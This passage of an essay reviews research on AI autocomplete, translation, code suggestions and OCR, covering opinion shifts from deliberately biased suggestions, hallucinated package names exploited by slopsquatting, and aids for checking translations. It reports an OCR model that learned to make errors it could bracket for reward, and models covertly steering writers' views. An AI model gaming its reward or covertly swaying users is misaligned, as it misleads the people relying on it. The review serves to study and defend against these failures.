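Scanner software can compare a finished image with the measurements behind it, but autocomplete has only the words typed so far. Many sentences could follow them, and the writer may not have chosen one yet. A suggestion therefore can't misreport its input as a transcript can, but it can be false, or something the writer would never have said. Once the writer accepts it and sends the message, it becomes the writer's own statement.

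### From the next word to the whole message

Older typing aids suggested one to three words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers avoided longer suggestions because reading one could take longer than typing it. Short suggestions also left little room for invention, since the writer usually had the word in mind already. With large language models, software began to offer whole sentences and then whole messages.

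In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how longer suggestions affect the writing process. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant, and showed each a replay of the session. The suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often while the writer was still planning a sentence. Writers then stopped composing and judged whether they agreed with the suggestion. One writer read the first four suggestions in full, then began pressing the tab key without reading to the end.

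Rejected suggestions also influenced the essays, since some writers argued against them and so wrote about a topic the software had picked. In logs of 1,291 sessions, the topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they had no say in which ideas the software suggested.

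### Experiments with biased suggestions

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University and elsewhere tested whether such suggestions also change what people think. Their two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had 2,582 participants and were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans in advance.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a question about testing, placed among unrelated survey questions to disguise it. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the autocomplete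 group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group without help on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale's range. This average doesn't show whether everyone moved slightly or, for example, half the group moved a full point.

The second experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to track how each person's views changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants' views shifted towards those in the suggestions, and the control group's did not.

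In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the software suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment to the US constitution. Anyone who pressed the tab key to accept this text stated a disputed legal claim as fact.

The list of arguments moved opinions less than autocomplete did. The preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. The list may also have had less effect because people skimmed it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. Participants might have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or one side's arguments might have come to mind more easily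 afterwards.

Roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, and Dolan reports that their views shifted too. This result is less certain than the main one because participants put themselves in that group by refusing the suggestions. Opponents of testing were presumably more likely to refuse arguments for it, which would make the shift look smaller than it was, but people who refuse suggestions may also differ from others in ways that make it look larger. Williams-Ceci says only that mere exposure "may be enough".

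About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers expected a warning to help, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A general warning may fail because it doesn't tell writers which arguments the software has left out. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may have to appear beside the suggestion itself.

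The assistants in these experiments were deliberately biased, so the results don't show what an ordinary assistant does. In the group's earlier experiment, with 1,506 participants, GPT-3 tended to go along with writers who argued strongly against the view it was meant to promote. To keep it promoting that view, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and will probably go along with the writer more often.

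The researchers measured the shift only in the short term, so nobody yet knows whether it lasts. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day, affect votes as well as survey answers, and mostly favour the same side.

### Whole paragraphs without a planted bias

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek without planting any bias. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements, list their reasons and write a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred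 the AI paragraph to their own.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. On scales of 0 to 100, they rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative, and these versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Part of this may be because the AI versions expressed the writers' opinions more accurately, since 52% of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better. But most writers did not want to appear more extreme.

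The model changed how the writer came across more when it had less to work with. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating, 10.2 with bullet points, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. With only a rating, the model had to supply every reason itself, and most writers approved those reasons unchanged.

Disclaimers did not make writers edit more in this study either. An instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not reduce the added extremity. A separate model trained to select less distorted drafts did reduce it, but users liked those drafts less.

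### False facts in suggested replies

Researchers have studied opinions in suggested text much more than false facts, such as a wrong date or a promise the sender never meant to make. The closest evidence on false facts comes from hospitals, where language models draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. The amount of editing does not measure how often the drafts contained invented content, because many edits added details about the patient.

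*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a simulation in which eye specialists judged 54% to 90% of GPT-4's replies appropriate, depending on the specialty. The other replies generally made unsuitable recommendations, gave incorrect information or left information out. GPT-4 is now an old model, so drafts from current models may be better.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a draft reply to a patient with elbow pain. The draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy and ended with a notice that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. A physician replaced the 103-word draft with a 59-word reply, but if a clinician sent such a draft unread, the notice would be false.

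### Software packages that do not exist

Code autocomplete sometimes recommends software packages that do not exist, and researchers can count these inventions. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers can install with a single command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package there. The names that language models invent follow the usual naming conventions. If an attacker registers an invented name and publishes malware under it, the next programmer who accepts the suggestion installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

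The attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found 205,474 different invented names. They then reran 500 prompts that had produced such names, ten times each. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the names reappeared every time. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models.

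In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | In Python | In JavaScript | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
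| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per response partly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Among the responses with code, its rate was about 3.1%. The last three models differ so little in the share of packages invented that the differences could be chance.

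The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models had hardly improved on it by early 2026. DeepSeek, which is openly available, caught up with the commercial models. The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data, which would make those models' rates look too low. But the models answered without looking anything up, and a coding tool that checks the registry should do better.

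Small models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and found that an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly half did not exist. Deterministic (greedy) decoding lowered the average only to 19.3%. Retrieval, which gives the model reference text, lowered it to 11.5%.

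The count depends partly on what qualifies as an invention. Churilov's earlier rates were about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as invented. Python programs sometimes import a package under a name that differs from its registry name, such as "yaml" for PyYAML.

### How often someone registers an invented name

Within about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data. At least one registration contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

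All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' tools. Churilov's list of these names was accidentally online for six months, but only one name was registered in that time, and its package was empty. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication on registrations. So far, the evidence suggests that the threat is real but that attackers seldom exploit it in this way.

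AI-generated instructions for coding agents spread the invented package name "react-codeshift", a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a batch of 47 instruction files added to a public project in October 2025. Other programmers copied the files, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 projects. Eriksen, who works for a security company, then registered the still-unclaimed name with a harmless package. After an initial burst, the package got one to four downloads on most days, which Eriksen attributes to AI agents following the instructions.

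Agents can also fill in a missing part of a real address. If a user asks for a project on the code-sharing site GitHub by name alone, the model has to supply the owner's account name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a 2026 study of how attackers could exploit wrong guesses about the owner, reports that models were wrong for 92% of recently popular projects. The projects were new, so the models had probably seen little about them in training.

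### Errors that a computer catches

Installing an invented package usually fails with an obvious error, because the registry has nothing to install. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes getting such an error after copying a command from a tool's own documentation, which may not have been written by AI. If someone had registered the missing name, the installer would have asked for permission to proceed, and Eriksen would have agreed. Once someone registers an invented name, it becomes dangerous and no longer produces the error that would have warned the user.

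Checking that a package exists is not enough either, because it may be a low-quality lookalike of a well-known project. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that also checks details such as a package's registry record. Half of the names it flagged were lookalikes already on PyPI. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names against a list of allowed packages while the model is still generating them, but a lookalike could pass if it were on the list.

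A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects many other inventions, such as a misnamed function. Some languages report these only when the program reaches the faulty line. Neither safeguard catches code that runs without errors but uses the wrong tax rate. A test would, but only if whoever wrote it knew the right rate.

A wrong word in prose doesn't produce an error message the way a failed installation does. If autocomplete writes Thursday instead of Tuesday in an email, the sentence is still grammatical and a spelling checker won't flag it. If the sender also misses the mistake, the recipient has no reason to doubt the date and may not discover the error until they turn up on the wrong day.

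## What users believe about these tools and which errors they notice

Someone who sends an email with the wrong day in it could have caught the mistake by rereading. People let such errors through for three main reasons. Some do not know that a generative model wrote the text. Others know but expect its mistakes to look garbled, so they trust any sentence that reads well. Others cannot check the text, for example because they cannot read the original language.

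The claim that users treat these tools as mere converters covers all three situations, but each situation needs a different remedy. A label saying that AI wrote a translation would inform someone who didn't know this, but it would do little for someone who already knows and can't read the Arabic original. Nearly all the direct evidence on what users notice comes from translation, and it is stronger on users' inability to check the output than on the other two situations.

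### Whether people know that the tools use AI

Surveys find that many people overlook AI in everyday products. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a late-2024 Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 US adults. In that survey, 36% said they had used a product with AI features in the past week, 50% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. But 99% had used at least one of six kinds of product that Gallup counts as AI-enabled, and 83% had used at least four.

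The six were voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping. Only the voice assistants clearly include a conversion tool, speech recognition. Someone who does not think of a weather forecast as AI may still know that a translation app uses it. The results were less stark in an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, where many Americans recognised common uses of AI but fewer identified all six on its list.

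In a survey commissioned by Samsung, 90% of Americans used AI on their phones but only 38% realised it (*AI is Already Revolutionizing the Mobile Phone Experience*, 2026). About a third (34%) did not know that autocorrect uses AI, so most people apparently did. Talker Research, which ran the survey, also reports that 57% of the 2,000 respondents felt confident they could describe what every feature on their phone does. Samsung has a commercial interest in showing that people already rely on AI, and the survey's definition of AI includes features as modest as automatic screen brightness.

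In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 5,119 US adults said which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and no answer about translation or transcription reached 3%. Yet *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that translation tools and chatbots were the AI technologies that both the public and people who work in the field used most in private life. More than half of each group used them.

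A first association doesn't show what people know, and none of these results shows whether they think a translation app can add something to a text. Someone can know that a tool is AI and still expect it to change only what they asked for, as the police officer in Westbrook, Maine, did with the photograph of seized drugs. People may not learn much about the technology by using it often. YouGov found in April 2026 that 41% of daily AI users knew what "LLM" stands for, compared with 34% of all Americans, although the question tests vocabulary more than understanding.

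### Clumsy errors and fluent errors

The idea that people watch for garbled text comes from *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a small pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat (2018). They showed 89 Americans five machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation, and asked how much they trusted the system. Only the fourth passage differed between groups. One group saw another good translation, one saw a clumsy translation, and one saw a fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

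The clumsy translation lowered average trust from 3.50 to 2.31, and the next good translation restored it. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants did not rate the misleading translation lower even after reading the correct version.

Martindale and Carpuat used only one passage of each kind and never tested whether participants noticed that the two versions contradicted each other. The clumsy passage was also so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, which is a good reason to trust a system less. The pilot is therefore better evidence that people react to clumsy text than that they don't mind false statements.

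*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which people had a chance to learn what a system gets wrong. A "mental model" here is a user's understanding of when a system succeeds and when it fails. The 45 participants heard French recordings sentence by sentence and saw English translations by Whisper, which can translate speech as well as transcribe it. Each of the 16 passages came with a multiple-choice question, which a separate language model answered from the English text. In 11 passages, a translation error would lead that model to the wrong answer.

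For each sentence, participants could accept Whisper's version or spend points on a professional translation. They scored best if they replaced only the sentences whose errors would affect the answer. Participants with fluent or intermediate French got better at this with practice, but those with basic French did not and tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

Participants learned most easily from sentences that were incomplete or unnatural, and from errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. Afterwards, they most often said they had learned to look for unnaturally literal translation. They had more trouble learning that the system did worse on sports than on science. There were only 13 to 18 people at each level of French, so the differences between the groups are rough estimates. Watching for unnatural sentences stops working once a system's errors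 read naturally.

### The museum study

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, followed up the 2018 pilot with a larger test in which translation errors affected a decision. They analysed responses from 452 visitors recruited at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find a lost item.

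Each visitor received four messages in Spanish with English translations. For each one, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had picked the right picture. The first and last translations were correct. The second and third contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three error types.

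| Type of error | Meaning of the Spanish | Translation shown | Pictures to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, harmless | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree | "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" | Speakers in a tree, or a wall of screens |
| Wrong meaning, harmless | I went up to the third floor | "Take it to the third floor" | Third-floor stairs, or a second-floor sign |
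| Wrong meaning, misleading | There were several small screens | "There were several girls in glasses" | A wall of framed screens, or a film of a girl in glasses |

The pictures determined whether a wrong translation did harm. Xiao and colleagues also used "girls in glasses" as a harmless error, by making the correct picture one of a globe of screens showing women in glasses.

The next table shows which errors each group noticed. A group counts as noticing an error if it rated translations with that error significantly worse than correct ones.

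| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose the wrong picture more often when misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The results for visitors who knew some Spanish fit the idea that people rely on garbled text as a warning. But visitors who knew no Spanish missed even nonsense like "aol", which English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials. Those visitors may have been unsure what a translation from an unfamiliar language should look like. Their group was also small, so the study could have failed to detect a modest effect.

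Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the type of error did not significantly affect confidence. Misled visitors therefore felt no doubt that might have prompted them to look again.

Finding out they had chosen wrongly changed visitors' attitudes slightly. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the translator again averaged 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning and 2.90 after misleading ones. It was lowest, at 2.81, after clumsy wording, although that wording had not led anyone to a wrong answer. Misled visitors were also more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that experiencing the effects of errors makes users reconsider. The statistics support this, but the drop was only a tenth of a point.

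They also conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they did not know what else to do, rather than because they felt sure of them. In the experiment, these visitors had to pick one of two pictures and the translation was their only clue, so following it was sensible. Outside a museum, they could ask a bilingual friend or put off the decision.

In *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI* (2020), a migrant said of arriving in a new country that "the only tool you have is the cell". Another used a phone camera to translate letters instead of asking volunteers for help. The translations were often inaccurate, and the people relying on them had difficulty telling when they were wrong.

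### Readers who can see the original

Showing people an original they can read does not always help them judge a translation. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 306 English speakers rate a system that supposedly translated English into Chinese and back. Participants saw the original next to the final English, which the researchers had prepared in advance. ChatGPT-4 had written an easy-to-read paraphrase of each original, and a researcher had revised it to make a second version that restored some of the lost content.

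The originals were simple stories or passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. In the table, overlap is the number of content words that appear in both the original and the translation, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Original | Version | Overlap | Quality (1 to 7) | Trust (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easier to read | 0.38 | 5.27 | 6.70 |
| Simple stories | Closer to the original | 0.71 | 5.85 | 7.43 |
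| *Meditations* | Easier to read | 0.14 | 5.21 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations* | Closer to the original | 0.45 | 5.23 | 6.57 |

For the simple stories, participants preferred the version closer to the original and trusted the system that had apparently produced it more. For the *Meditations*, they rated both versions about equally, and the small difference in trust could be due to chance. The easier version had lost most of the original's wording, but its average rating was still slightly above "good".

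The participants may have found the old prose too hard to compare line by line. Or they may have noticed the losses but accepted them in exchange for readable text, since the question asked only for an overall rating. Mao and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. They used only two texts of each kind and tested the two versions in different periods between 2023 and 2025, so something other than the wording may have affected the ratings.

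Every participant saw the original, so the study does not show how people would rate the versions without seeing it. Readers who see only the translation cannot notice what it leaves out, so they would presumably have less reason to prefer the closer version.

### Trying a tool on texts with known answers

Users can also judge a translation tool by giving it something they already understand. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, added translation by a language model in January 2025, after an influx of American users. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) analysed 6,723 comments on the platform's announcements. Of the 3,045 comments that two language models both classed as opinions, 78% were positive and 18% negative. Many of the complaints were from users who could not find or use the feature.

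Other commenters tested the translator with Morse code, Braille and abbreviations such as "xswl", Chinese internet slang for "I'm dying laughing". One posted a string of numeric character codes, which the system correctly rendered as "I LOVE YOU". One of the platform's own posts had a row of symbols as its title, which may have encouraged people to post codes. Many also tried ordinary language, mostly greetings, names and single words.

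These are real checks, because the users typically knew the right answer. But a Morse message has only one correct reading, while the translation of a long post about a family quarrel can be fluent and still blame the wrong person. He warns that success with codes may lead users to trust the system on languages they can't read. That is plausible, but the comments don't show what anyone believed afterwards, and people who respond to a product announcement may be more enthusiastic than most users.

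### Transcripts, scans and enhanced images

There is much less evidence on scanned text and enlarged photographs, and what exists on transcripts mostly describes how people use them. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* explains that in Norway the recording of a police interview is the evidence, but in practice people use the transcript as a signed copy of it. The police are supposed to read the report aloud for the suspect to approve, and the defence should have a chance to examine it. Errors could therefore matter in these transcripts, as they could in the AI-drafted notes that doctors at Davis left unchanged, but neither case shows how often readers overlook them.

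Evidence about jurors is also indirect. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), public defenders described judges and jurors as reluctant to question forensic software. One said they "believe that [technology] is magic". Many of the examples involved DNA software, and defence lawyers may underestimate the scepticism of people they failed to persuade.

Research on ordinary video gives some reason for concern. Law Week Colorado's *AI adds complexity to challenges with video evidence* quotes the researcher Ristovska as saying that people still assume "video speaks for itself", although slow motion, for example, makes actions look more deliberate. Above the Law reports that judges, lawyers and jurors are largely unaware of such influences. Criminal Legal News argues that AI-enhanced footage reaches jurors as a clearer view of reality, but this claim is not an experimental result. A direct test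 would be to show some mock jurors the original footage and others an enhanced version, then compare what they believed had happened.

Most Americans do not seem confident that they can recognize AI images. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 31% thought they could always or usually tell a photograph of a real person from an AI image, and 25% thought the same about text. But the question was about images made entirely by AI. Someone who doubts a portrait from an unknown website may still trust a sharpened version of their own photograph.

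### When not checking is reasonable

If a tool is nearly always right and checking takes time, a user who doesn't check may be making a sensible choice. Nobody compares a translated menu with a dictionary word by word. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on four quantities, and it pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains a harmful error, d is the chance that a check would find it, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the time a check takes. If a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, it is worthwhile only when the loss is greater than 2/p minutes. The table shows this threshold for three error rates.

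| Output | Chance of an error | Loss above which a two-minute check pays |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by a large language model, invented content (Alibaba study) | 1 in 3,000 | 100 hours |
| News passage translated in 2016, fluent but misleading | 1 in 101 | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| AI-drafted clinical note, serious error (Davis pilot) | 1 in 19 | 38 minutes |

The middle rate comes from Martindale and Carpuat, who counted 434 such segments among 43,911 in a translation competition. The three rates measure different faults, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Because the Alibaba rate leaves out ordinary mistranslations, 100 hours is too high a threshold for anyone who needs an accurate translation. By this calculation, it is still reasonable to leave a menu or a friend's holiday post unchecked, but a clinical note is worth checking because a patient can easily lose more than 38 minutes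 to a wrong drug.

The points in the French experiment worked in the same way. A correct answer earned 12 points, and a missed error lost 6. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence reduced the reward to 9. A player who suspected only one sentence could replace it and be sure of 9 points, or accept it and expect 12 − 18p, where p is the chance that it contained an error. Replacing it was the better choice if p was above one in six.

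Over all 16 passages, a player who accepted everything would have scored −6 points, and one who replaced everything would have scored 0. Participants averaged 45, so choosing what to check was much better than either extreme. When the software highlighted suspected errors, participants answered 70% of questions correctly, compared with 65% without help, but averaged 39 points instead of 47. Han and colleagues explain that people often replaced whatever was highlighted, whether or not it mattered for the question.

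The case for not checking also depends on users knowing roughly how often the tool is wrong. They learn this mainly from the errors they notice, and they miss most of the fluent ones. If a tool makes a harmful error in one output in 100 and a user notices a fifth of these errors, the user will think the rate is one in 500. They would then think a two-minute check worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 1,000 minutes, when the correct threshold is 200. People can also miss a tool's effects on themselves, like the writers who denied that biased autocomplete suggestions had influenced them.

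People also don't always consider whether a tool is worth using before they use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", though almost none had said they would. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. If people use AI out of habit, they may accept its output the same way.

People who can't read the original have almost no chance of noticing an error in a translation, so checking it themselves isn't worth the time, however much is at stake. They can accept the translation or pay somebody who knows the language. If an interpreter charges $50 and the chance of a harmful error is 1%, hiring one is worthwhile when the error would cost more than $5,000. An error in a restaurant menu is unlikely to cost that much, but one in an asylum claim could, and the person making the claim may not have the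 $50.

The calculation also changes when someone else bears the loss. A doctor who signs a note without reading it saves two minutes, but the patient may take the wrong drug. A police officer who sharpens a suspect's photograph saves time on the search, but a person who resembles the invented face may have to prove they were somewhere else.

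## Interface designs that help users check the output

An interface can make checking more worthwhile by making it quicker or more likely to find an error. A general warning is easy to add, but warnings did not help the writers who used biased autocomplete.

A useful design helps people accept more of the good output and reject more of the bad. A design that only made people more suspicious could lead them to reject good translations along with bad ones. The highlights in the French experiment had a little of this effect, because they led people to pay to replace sentences whose errors did not matter.

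### Four aids for a translation the user cannot read

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four aids for checking translations on English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined that they wanted to share official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English and a machine translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review. They then saw one of the aids and decided again. The analysis covered 72 people, 18 for each aid.

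Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe to share. Nearly all the others contained a serious error that researchers had inserted, usually a changed or missing piece of information.

The first of the aids used error highlights to colour suspect words in the Spanish text by severity. For the second, Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote a short assessment of the translation. The third was a back-translation, in which Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English so that participants could compare it with the original.

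The fourth aid was a question-and-answer table. Llama 3 wrote two or three questions about the English sentence, then answered each one twice, once from that sentence and once from the back-translation. For a sentence about the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, one question might be "Who declared the pandemic?" Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

The table shows decisions before and after participants saw the aid. The figures for good and bad translations come from the study's counts of how decisions changed.

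| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% | 59.3% → 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% | 63.4% → 69.3% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% | 60.3% → 71.6% |
| Question-and-answer table | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% | 65.9% → 76.5% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant for every aid except the highlights. Final accuracy was highest with the tables, significantly higher than with the highlights or the explanations, but not significantly higher than with back-translation. But the group with the tables started with the highest accuracy, and back-translation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 percentage points, compared with 10.6). The experiment is therefore good evidence for aids that help people compare, but weak evidence that the tables are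 better than plain back-translation.

The explanations worked partly by lowering trust. Participants who read them rejected many more bad translations but accepted slightly fewer good ones. Explanations, back-translations and tables led people to correct almost the same number of wrong decisions (69, 68 and 68 out of 360). But explanations led people to change 48 right decisions to wrong ones, compared with 26 for back-translations and 28 for tables.

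Showing users a comparison may work better than giving them a verdict, because they can judge the comparison themselves. Someone who knows no Spanish can't tell when Llama 3 wrongly criticises a good Spanish sentence, but they can see where a back-translation differs from the original. They can then decide whether the difference matters, as a changed date in a quarantine rule does and a synonym usually doesn't. One participant with a table reported going back to the phrase whenever an answer was blue.

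The highlights also had the disadvantage of marking words in a language the participants could not read. Participants rated them the most mentally demanding aid, at 4.94 out of 7, compared with about 4 for the others. Highlights might work better if they also marked the matching English words.

Participants rated the explanations, back-translations and tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5 on average, so their ratings did not reflect the weakness of the explanations.

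These results may not apply to ordinary use. Half of the translations were bad, far more than a user would normally see, and inserted errors may be easier to expose than errors the system makes itself. A current language model might also write better explanations than Llama 3. Even with the tables, participants would have shared 31% of the bad translations. Back-translation also helps only the sender, because the neighbour who receives the Spanish text can't read the English original to compare the two.

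### Physicians and discharge instructions

An earlier experiment had less favourable results for back-translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate, and were asked whether they would give each translation to a patient.

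The physicians first decided without help. They then saw the same sentences with either a back-translation or a quality estimate, which was a separate model's label for how much of the meaning the translation had preserved. The researchers scored each decision on correctness and the physician's confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Quality estimates raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

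But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For four of the sentences, the table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
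| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Bilingual physicians judged nine of the translations at least moderately risky, and the quality model gave two of those nine its best label. A physician who had only that label could not have spotted the mistake in either one.

The physicians with quality estimates did better on good translations, which explains how they could do better overall. Back-translation may have made the other group doubt some translations that were fine, because the software can make errors when translating back into English. It can also hide an error by turning a wrong Chinese word back into the right English one. Savoldi and colleagues say the method's soundness is still debated.

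Back-translation worked better in the later Spanish experiment, where it helped with both good and bad translations. Google Translate may be more reliable between English and Spanish, or it may have improved by then. The studies also differ in their participants and texts, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

The physicians preferred quality estimates to back-translation, although the estimates were the weaker safeguard against dangerous errors. They rated their confidence in using the quality estimates in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the system with back-translation. The features they most often wanted were a simple indication of whether a translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medical error categories. A combined design could use a quality estimate to pick out sentences to check and a back-translation to show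 what might be wrong with them.

### Brackets around doubtful text

An OCR model can mark the words it may have got wrong. Guan and colleagues trained a vision-language model to transcribe damaged pages and put brackets around any passage it rates as unreliable, so readers can see where the model is still guessing.

Training has to make the brackets informative, since a model could avoid responsibility by bracketing everything. A published summary of the work by Guan and colleagues gives a reward that, in its simplest form, is:

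R = (1 − e) + 0.9 × e × F

Here e is the share of the text that the model gets wrong. F, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the brackets match the errors. Like the F1 score, it combines precision and recall, but gives precision more weight.

Suppose the model gets 20 words wrong on a page of 100.

| Words in brackets | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 |
| All 100 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
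| Only the 20 wrong ones | 1 | 0.98 |

A model that brackets every word scores little better than one that brackets none, because most of the bracketed words are right. It scores much higher by bracketing the words it actually got wrong.

The factor of 0.9 discourages the model from making errors on purpose and then bracketing them. Even with perfect brackets, the reward is 1 − 0.1e, so every extra error lowers it. Raising the factor to 1 made the brackets match the errors better, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.7% because the model had learned to produce errors it could mark. The full formula also halves the second part of the reward when the transcript's length is far off. Otherwise, the model could skip a difficult passage and get credit for a bracket next to the gap.

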